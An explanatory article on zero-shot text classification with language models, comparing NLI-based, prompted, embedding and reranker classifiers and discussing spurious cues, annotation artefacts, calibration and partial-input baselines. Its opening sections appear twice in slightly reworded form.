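# Spurious cues, annotation artefacts and overconfidence in zero-shot text classification with language models

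## How a language model classifies without training examples, and where its errors can come from

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or customers' messages by the department that should answer them. For decades the usual way to build a classifier was to collect several thousand texts, pay people to label them, and fit a statistical model to the result. Using a large language model is cheaper. The user gives the model the category names and a text, and uses the category it returns. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. Social scientists now use it to code documents, platforms use it to screen posts, and AI developers use it to label training data.

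Classifiers trained on labelled examples of their task have two well-documented faults. They often rely on words that correlate with a label in the training data but don't determine it, and they often report probabilities higher than their accuracy. A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on examples of its task, but it can still rely on such words because of how the model was trained and how the user gets a label from it.

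### From predicting words to assigning labels

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, given the text around them. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting hidden or upcoming tokens in a vast amount of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as reviews labelled by sentiment. Post-training is what developers do after pre-training to make a model follow instructions. It includes instruction tuning, which uses written instructions paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

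Suppose the task is to label this product review positive or negative: "I nearly sent this kettle back in the first week because the lid leaked. The seller posted a new lid, and I have used it every day since." Most people would label it positive, although its strongest words are complaints.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed a zero-shot method that works for any set of labels. Earlier studies had trained a classifier on some categories, say five topics out of ten, and counted the rest as zero-shot. Yin and colleagues required that the classifier see no labelled data for any of its labels. Their method uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To classify a review as positive or negative, the method takes the review as the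 premise and uses a template to turn each label into a hypothesis, "this review is positive" and "this review is negative". A model fine-tuned on NLI data, called an entailment-based classifier, then scores both hypotheses and assigns the label with the higher probability of entailment.

The templates in the 2019 paper were "this text is about ?" for topics, "this text expresses ?" for emotions and "the people there need ?" for reports from disaster areas. Yin and colleagues replaced the question mark with either the label name or its dictionary definition from WordNet, a lexical database. They fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, separately on three NLI datasets and combined the results. The combination reached 45.7% accuracy on ten topics from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, where always giving the same answer yields 10%. On emotions and disaster needs it reached F1 scores of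 25.2 and 38.0 out of 100. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. A BERT model trained on Wikipedia's category labels instead did better on topics, at 52.1%, but worse on the other two tasks. These scores are now out of date, but the method is still in use.

A model that generates text needs no NLI training. The user puts the review into a prompt that ends with something like "Sentiment:" and computes how probable each label name is as the continuation. Suppose the name of label $y$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the prompt is $x$, and $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The probability of the whole name is the product over its tokens, and dividing by the total for all permitted labels turns the results into a distribution over the label set $\mathcal{Y}$:

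$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} q(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \prod_{j=1}^{n'} q(t'_j \mid x, t'_{<j})}$$

Suppose that after the kettle review the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over continuations such as "Mixed" or "The reviewer". Dividing the two label probabilities by their sum gives 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative". Many users take that 0.75 as the classifier's confidence, but more than half of the original probability was outside the label set, some of it on "Mixed", which is arguably the best description of the review.

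Multiplying token probabilities also puts long label names at a disadvantage, because each extra token adds a factor below one. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared several remedies, such as dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, on eleven open-weight models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The choice of remedy made little difference to accuracy. With plain-text labels, and excluding the two smallest Llama models, mean accuracy was 0.723 under every scoring rule. Cook and Song also found that it is enough to score the tokens where labels diverge, since the others are forced (after "very pos", the rest of "very positive" must follow). On the three largest label sets, this saved 88 to 96% of the decoding steps, with comparable results.

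The simplest approach is free generation, in which the model writes its answer and a program searches it for a label. This sometimes fails because the output contains no valid label or breaks the requested format. Cook and Song recorded such errors in 0.22% of cases for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family and 0.01% for the 31-billion-parameter model. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by allowing only tokens that continue a permitted label. Its mean accuracy was almost the same as that of free generation (0.723 against 0.724). Replacing the label names with single letters, a common shortcut, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

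Methods with similar accuracy can disagree about a particular set of texts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign, measured the sentiment of the same news articles with an entailment-based classifier, a prompted language model and a conventional fine-tuned classifier. The language model and the fine-tuned classifier both showed a highly significant difference in neutrality, but the entailment-based classifier did not show this difference.

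Two more families of models come from search technology. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the chosen label is the one whose description lies nearest to the review. A reranker scores how relevant a document is to a query. For classification, the review is the query and a sentence containing the label is the document. One current reranker, Qwen3-Reranker, is itself a language model. Its prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the document meets the requirements, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

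### How the methods compare

The broadest comparison is *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), which tested 38 models on 22 English datasets: eleven on topics (including toxic language), six on sentiment, three on users' intentions and two on emotions. All models received the same label descriptions. For Amazon product reviews, these were "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" and the same sentence with "negative". The paper scores models by macro F1, which averages F1 over the labels with equal weight, so a classifier gains nothing by always choosing the most common label. The table gives the model with the highest overall score in each family.

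| Family | Best model (parameters) | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Overall macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with no further training | BERT-large (340 million) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Entailment-based classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large (304 million) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large (434 million) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
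| Instruction-tuned language model | Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker (8 billion) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Model size explains only part of the ranking. Among instruction-tuned models with three to four billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini scored 0.43, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.65. The benchmark includes no model larger than 12 billion parameters or newer than 2025, so it doesn't cover the large commercial systems.

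Aarab's results may also understate how well the language models can classify. The models had to answer with a single character per option, which lowered accuracy in Cook and Song's tests and is poorly suited to Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries with 77 labels. Qwen3-4B scored 0.37 there. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, point out that letters run out at 26 options. They used numbers instead, and a newer model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, classified 69.0% of the Banking77 queries correctly without any fine-tuning. The model and the measure both differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the letters, but I would be surprised if they explained none of it.

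## How a language model classifies without training examples, and where its errors can come from

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, news stories into sport and politics, or customers' messages by the department that should answer them. For decades the usual way to build a classifier was to collect several thousand texts, pay people to label them, and fit a statistical model to the result. Using a large language model is cheaper. The user gives the model a text and the names of the categories, and takes the category it outputs. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. Social scientists now use it to code documents, platforms to screen posts, and AI developers to label training data.

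Older classifiers have two well-documented faults. Their predictions often depend on words that happen to appear with a label in the training data but don't determine it, and the probabilities they report are often higher than their accuracy. A zero-shot classifier can have the first fault too, even though it has no training data for its task, because of how the model was trained and how the user gets a label out of it.

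### From predicting words to assigning labels

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, given the text around them. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers adjust its parameters to make it better at predicting hidden or upcoming tokens in a vast amount of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as reviews paired with their sentiment. Post-training is what developers do after pre-training to make a model follow instructions. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on written instructions paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

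A model might have to label this product review positive or negative: "I nearly sent this kettle back in the first week because the lid leaked. The seller posted a new lid, and I have used it every day since." Most people would call it positive, although its strongest words are complaints.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed a way to classify text without training examples that works for any set of labels. Earlier studies had trained a classifier on some categories, say five topics out of ten, and counted the rest as zero-shot. Yin and colleagues set a stricter condition, in which the classifier never sees labelled data for any of its labels. Their method relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To classify a review as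 positive or negative, the method uses the review as the premise and puts each label into a template to form a hypothesis, here "this review is positive" and "this review is negative". A model fine-tuned on NLI data, called an entailment-based classifier, then scores both hypotheses and assigns the label with the higher probability of entailment.

The templates in the 2019 paper were "this text is about ?" for topics, "this text expresses ?" for emotions and "the people there need ?" for reports from disaster areas. Yin and colleagues filled the gap with either the label name or its definition from WordNet, a lexical database. They fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, separately on three NLI datasets and then combined the three results. The combination reached 45.7% accuracy on ten topics from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, where always giving the same answer yields 10%. On emotions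 and disaster needs, it had F1 scores of 25.2 and 38.0 out of 100. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. Another BERT model, trained on Wikipedia's category labels, did better on topics, at 52.1%, but worse on the other two tasks. People still use the method, although these scores are out of date.

A model that generates text needs no NLI training. The user puts the review into a prompt that ends with something like "Sentiment:" and computes how probable each label name is as the continuation. Suppose the name of label $y$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the prompt is $x$, and $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The probability of the whole name is the product over its tokens, and dividing by the total for all permitted labels turns the results into a distribution over the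 label set $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} q(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \prod_{j=1}^{n'} q(t'_j \mid x, t'_{<j})}$$

Suppose that after the kettle review the model gives 0.30 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative", and the other 0.60 to continuations such as "Mixed" or "The reviewer". Dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative". These figures leave out the 0.60 outside the label set, including the share on "Mixed", which is arguably the best description of the review. Many users still take the 0.75 as the classifier's confidence.

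Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long label names, because each extra token adds another factor below one. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared several remedies, such as dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Their tests covered eleven open-weight models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The choice of remedy had little effect on accuracy. With plain-text labels, and excluding two small Llama models, mean accuracy was 0.723 under every scoring rule. They also tried scoring only the points at which labels diverge. If only one label begins with "not", the rest of that label is already determined and needs no scoring. On the three largest label sets, this cut the number of decoding steps by 88 to 96%, with comparable results.

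The simplest approach is free generation, in which the model writes its answer and a program searches the answer for a label. This fails when the output contains no valid label or breaks the requested format. Cook and Song recorded such errors in 0.22% of cases for the smallest model they tested from Google's Gemma 4 family and 0.01% for the one with 31 billion parameters. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by allowing only tokens that continue a permitted label. Its mean accuracy was almost the same as that of free generation (0.723 against 0.724). Replacing the label names with single letters, a common shortcut, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

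Two respectable methods can disagree about the same texts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign, measured the sentiment of the same news articles with an entailment-based classifier, a prompted language model and a conventional fine-tuned classifier. The language model and the fine-tuned classifier showed a highly significant difference in neutrality, but the entailment-based classifier did not.

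Two more families of models come from search technology. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and the classifier picks the label whose description is closest to the review. A reranker scores how relevant a document is to a query. For classification, the review is the query and a sentence containing the label is the document. One recent reranker, Qwen3-Reranker, is a language model. Its prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the document meets the requirements, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

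### How the methods compare

The broadest comparison is *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), which tested 38 models on 22 English datasets. Eleven of the datasets cover topics (including toxic language), six sentiment, three users' intentions and two emotions. All models received the same label descriptions. For Amazon product reviews, these were "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" and the same sentence with "negative". *BTZSC* scores models by macro F1, which averages F1 over the labels with equal weight, so a classifier gains little by always choosing the most common label. The table shows the model with the highest overall score in each family.

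| Family | Best model (parameters) | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Overall macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with no further training | BERT-large (340 million) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Entailment-based classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large (304 million) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large (434 million) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
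| Instruction-tuned language model | Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker (8 billion) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Model size explains only part of the ranking. Among instruction-tuned models with three to four billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini scored 0.43, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.65. The largest models in the benchmark have 12 billion parameters and the newest date from 2025, so it doesn't measure the large commercial systems.

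Aarab's results may also understate the language models' accuracy. The models had to answer with a single character per option, a shortcut that reduced accuracy in Cook and Song's tests. This format is poorly suited to Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries with 77 labels, on which Qwen3-4B scored 0.37. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, point out that letters run out at 26 options. They used numbers instead, and Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size, classified 69.0% of the Banking77 queries correctly without any fine-tuning. The single characters probably explain some of the gap, but we can't attribute all of it to them because the models and measures also differ.

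The Jev in that title is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that takes a question and a set of options and returns a probability for each option. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) describes its niche as making many fast, cheap zero-shot decisions. TypeSafe AI has not published the weights or the training recipe, but Jev's performance may not depend much on what is secret. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that open instruction-tuned models perform comparably with no fine-tuning. In Cook and Song's tests, the largest Gemma 4 model had the best mean accuracy, 0.803, slightly above Jev's 0.788.

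Sentiment is clearly the easiest part of Aarab's benchmark. On Amazon reviews, the best reranker scores 0.96, and BART-large-MNLI, an entailment-based classifier from 2020, already scores 0.93. These scores measure how closely a model's labels match the dataset's labels, but they don't show which features of the reviews produced the match.

### Cues, artefacts, shortcuts and confidence

A spurious cue is a feature of the input that goes with a label in some data but does not make the label correct. In the kettle review, "sent back" is one. Reviews that contain the phrase are presumably negative more often than not, so it is decent evidence for a negative label, but here that label is wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a tool for finding such cues, which looks for surface patterns that appear consistently across examples but are not logically necessary for the task. The tool expresses each candidate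 as a true-or-false test that can be applied to any text, so one candidate could be "contains the phrase 'sent back'".

An annotation artefact is a spurious cue that comes from the way people wrote, chose or labelled the texts in a dataset. For example, if a retailer builds a test set and takes all the negative reviews from the form that customers fill in when they return goods, nearly every negative text will mention sending something back, and hardly any positive text will. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of problems with machine-learning datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) cite a more troubling case from a real dataset for detecting toxic comments, in which words for queer identities appeared disproportionately in comments labelled "toxic".

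A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious cue. For example, the rule "if the text mentions sending the item back, answer negative" works on the retailer's test set but fails on the kettle example.

An artefact is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a property of a model. People easily confuse the two because, in conventional training, many shortcuts come from artefacts in the training data, as Paullada and colleagues report. An artefact exists even if no model ever trains on the data, and anyone can find it by counting words. To find a shortcut, which word counts cannot reveal, one has to change the text, or find texts in which the cue does not match the label, and see what the model does. A model can ignore a dataset's many artefacts, or follow a shortcut on texts that contain none.

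A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the reviews that it labels with 80% confidence. If it is right about only 65% of them, it is overconfident. The confidence may be a probability like the 0.75 above, or the model may state it in words or numbers in its answer, which is called verbalised confidence. A classifier that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, even though it isn't highly accurate. Low confidence isn't necessarily a defect either, and 60% might be reasonable for the kettle review. Cook and Song note that uncertainty in classification tends to come from the ambiguity of the task, whereas in question answering it comes from missing knowledge.

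Shortcuts can make a classifier overconfident. The rule about "sent back" treats the kettle review and a real complaint the same way, so a classifier that follows it can be equally confident about both.

### How a cue can matter without a training set

A conventionally trained classifier learns shortcuts from its labelled examples. If "sent back" appears with the label "negative" a few thousand times, fitting the model to those examples gives the phrase its weight. A zero-shot classifier has not been trained on such examples, so this does not explain its shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) raises the same problem for models that handle images as well as text: spurious correlations are usually described as links between a feature and a target label in the training data, but this account does not apply because pre-training does not aim to predict the labels of any particular task.

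A spurious cue can still affect zero-shot results through associations from pre-training, the datasets used in later training, the wording of the prompt and labels, or artefacts in the test set.

Pre-training text is full of associations between words and judgements. For example, people who write about returning a product are usually annoyed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) argues that the associations a model has learned carry over into its predictions on every later task. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applied software-testing methods to language models, gives a small example. The sentence "This software is very complicated" was classified as negative, but as neutral when "complex" replaced "complicated". This is weaker evidence of an error than it seems, because a human reader might also hear a slight difference between the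 two words. Swapping "poor" for "bad" caused no failures.

Brand names are a clearer case, because a brand name is not part of a reviewer's opinion. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that language models of that year linked local brands with negative attributes more readily than they did global brands. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, the correlation was 0.39 in one direction of the test and 0.57 in the other. For Google's small Gemma 7B, it was under 0.1 in both directions and not statistically significant in one.

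Those models are long out of date. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current ones, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person either the name of one of 995 public figures or a control name. They told the models to label occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone and, if the text did not determine a label, to say so. None of the models ever gave the famous person's label when the text contradicted it ("a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada"). But when the text contained only a detail such as the person having joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous namesake's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. The differences for age and country were 14.9 and 6.8 points.

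Wang and Song did not test whether brand names affect classification the way people's names do. If they do, a well-known kettle brand would have little effect on the label a model gives a review with a clear verdict, but it could change the label of a review that is lukewarm or says very little.

Later training does use labelled data, but for other tasks. Entailment-based classifiers train on NLI datasets and can learn whatever cues those datasets contain. Aarab excluded SNLI, one of the best-known NLI datasets, from the training of the benchmark's own classifiers because of concerns about data quality and label bias. Instruction-tuned models train on large collections of tasks, some of which may closely resemble the user's task.

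Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, showed how a model can pick up a spurious cue at this stage. They fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which each type of fact (the country of a place, the genre of a work) always came in its own grammatical pattern. The instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly when they came in the pattern used in training, but 40% when they came in the pattern of another type of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the training pattern made almost no difference (93%), so the model was relying on grammar where it should have relied on meaning.

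They then looked for the same profile with instructions from FlanV2, a collection that developers use for instruction tuning. When labelling the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 0.85 if the instruction used synonyms within its usual pattern and 0.48 if the pattern came from another domain. Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop in that comparison, though it did in others. The test depends on knowing what a model was trained on, which Meta and OpenAI have not published, so the results are weaker evidence for Llama 4 and GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026.

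The prompt and the label names are also input, and they can contain cues. In the 2019 experiments, one of the three BERT models got 44.9% of the Yahoo topics right with label names in the template and 14.5% with dictionary definitions, although the name and the definition stand for the same category. Yin and colleagues also observed that "water", "shelter" and "food" worked well as labels, partly, they thought, because these are common words that a system can match to the text. Such a match is also a cue, and it could mislead a sentiment classifier when a buyer complains that a medical test kit "came back positive twice and was wrong both times", because the complaint contains the label name "positive".

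Instructions unrelated to the categories can also affect the labels a model gives. When Wang and Song added a sentence promising a bonus for every specific label, the rate at which labels came from outside the text rose by 12.4 percentage points. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place in the project raised it by 8.7 points.

Although the model does not train on the test set, the test set can hide a shortcut the model already uses. Suppose a model associates "sent back" with "negative" from pre-training, and someone tests it on the retailer's reviews from the returns form. The score will be close to perfect but will be very little evidence of how the model would handle the kettle example. Paullada and colleagues collect similar results from conventional training, where models still did well on reading comprehension tests when they received only part of each input, or the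 words in scrambled order. Aarab also cautions that the benchmark's datasets are public and that some may be in the tested models' pre-training text, which developers often document only in part.

Checking labels against the facts does not always reveal that they lack support from the text either. In Wang and Song's study, 98.6% of the unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied were true of the famous namesake, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopedia would have marked nearly all of them correct.

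## Datasets that can be solved from part of the input

To test whether a dataset's labels can be predicted from part of the input, researchers remove a part of each item that the task depends on and measure how many labels a classifier still gets right. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure as choosing the part to keep, removing the rest from the training and test items, and then training a new model from scratch and testing it on what is left. This model is called a partial-input baseline. If nobody can do the task without the removed part, the model should do no better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

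Natural language inference suits this test well because no one can tell whether "a man is asleep" follows from a premise without seeing the premise.

### Labels without the premise

The premises in SNLI are photo captions. For each caption, paid crowd workers wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, where the majority baseline is about 35%.

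Gururangan and colleagues traced this to the shortcuts that crowd workers use to write quickly. For a sentence that had to be true, workers made the caption vaguer, so that a guitar became an "instrument", a dog an "animal", and an exact number "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail that the caption left open, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or a reason starting with "because". For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that the person in the photo was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. The word "cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

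Some of these words may have come from the instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of true hypotheses. The artefact doesn't make any single item wrong, so people who check items one by one won't notice it.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural classifier, which beat the majority baseline on six. The table shows five of the ten, with the best result published at the time for each using the full input.

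| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older annotated dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
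| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a name or noun | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

SNLI has the largest gain, which fits the explanation about crowd workers, but no worker wrote the hypotheses in SPR and the classifier still beat the best full-input system there. SPR asks whether statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient" are true, and anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can answer without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem, since the classifier is using a regularity of the real world. In FN+, another of the ten datasets, a program had made some of the hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words ("That is the way the system creations"), so bad grammar was a good sign that the answer was "not entailed". All three datasets have high hypothesis-only scores, and finding out why required reading the items.

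### Arguments without the argument

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on a task that seems to need more reasoning. Each item has a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly"), a reason ("People can choose not to use Google") and two candidate assumptions. The model must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. The right choice here is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best run reached 77% accuracy, three points below people without training in the task.

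BERT's best run still reached 71% accuracy with the claim and the reason removed. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of items. Choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then built a challenge set by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Every cue in the assumptions now pointed to the right answer in one copy and the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, which is chance.

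Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The 71% score alone would not support that, because a model that can reach 71% from cues might use a better method when given the whole argument. The challenge set result is much stronger evidence, although it comes from one model trained on only 1,210 items.

### A statistical test for single words

Counting words shows which ones go with a label, but it takes a statistical test to tell an artefact from a coincidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed one. Take a word that occurs $n$ times. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ the share we would expect if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 in SNLI because its three labels are about equally common. Then

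$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

measures how far the word is from uninformative, in standard errors. Suppose a word occurs in 100 items and 60 of them are contradictions. The excess is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.222/100} = 0.047$, and $z$ is about 5.7.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some will have a high $z$ by chance. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this by dividing their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. The word in the example is above this threshold. In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, which gives a $z$ of about 10. The word "arts" occurs seven times, six of them in entailments, but its $z$ is only 2.9, which is below the threshold.

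Because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, the test also detects common words that are only slightly associated with a label. A word that occurs 10,000 times and has one label in 36% of cases has a $z$ of 5.7, the same as the word in the example. In SNLI, the two words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who thinks of items at random but discards an item with probability $r$ if it pairs a certain word with the "wrong" one of two labels. Of the remaining items with that word, a share of $1/(2-r)$ have the favoured label. If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6% however many items the writer produces. But the standard error shrinks as the word appears more often, so after about 9,000 occurrences the word exceeds the threshold.

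Gardner and colleagues also checked whether trained models respond to such words. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a model each word on its own. A small model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They point out that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

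### Does every informative word count as an artefact?

The test rests on the strong assumption that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label. Gardner and colleagues apply this even to "amazing" in film reviews. The word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by it alone. In their view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often people use the word in praise, and a test of language understanding should remove that correlation.

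Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this puts very different words in the same class. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the label, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does. Eisenstein also shows that correlations like the one for "amazing" arise even when the writers are unbiased. For "delicious" to be uninformative, people would have to write "wasn't delicious" in bad reviews as often as they write "was delicious" in good ones. He recommends looking for words that predict the label even though changing them should not change it, and argues that finding them takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and adds that words the label does depend on are more common.

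Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that removing the correlations is worthwhile. Their toy dataset has four items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset passes the single-word test. A model that memorises the pairs will still get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing word pairs as well would leave correlations in longer phrases, and balancing phrases of every length would leave nothing to learn. They also think a model should have default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, for texts that don't spell everything out. As one alternative, they suggest using models with few or no examples instead of fine-tuning on large datasets.

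Eisenstein's objection seems right for classification work. On product reviews, the test would flag both an unpopular brand name and the word "excellent", but only the brand name is a spurious cue. The $z$ value is still useful for listing possible spurious cues, which someone who understands the task then has to check.

### From the dataset to the model

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three models trained on full SNLI items scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this conclusion, but the 72.7% is evidence against the stronger claim that the model used only the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction, so a model that worked the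 same way would have scored close to zero.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise when the hypothesis alone gives away the label. They chose items that a simple classifier or a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis as it was. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the new premise she rides it through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been trained on SNLI, including its artefacts, but still gave the new label in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For changes from neutral to entailment the figure was only 42%, which doesn't match the paper's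 statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Each figure is based on just 50 items, but together they suggest that the model uses the premise most of the time.

Models trained on the same data can also differ in the cues they use. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. *UNMASK* found ten cues in that dataset that passed its statistical checks, then tested whether models depended on them. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no cue that the models used.

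A quicker check is to train a model on full items and remove the premise only at test time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MultiNLI. Accuracy fell to between 35 and 36% for all three, about the majority baseline, which the paper counts in their favour. This result is weak evidence, because a model that was not trained on empty premises may give nearly every such item the same label.

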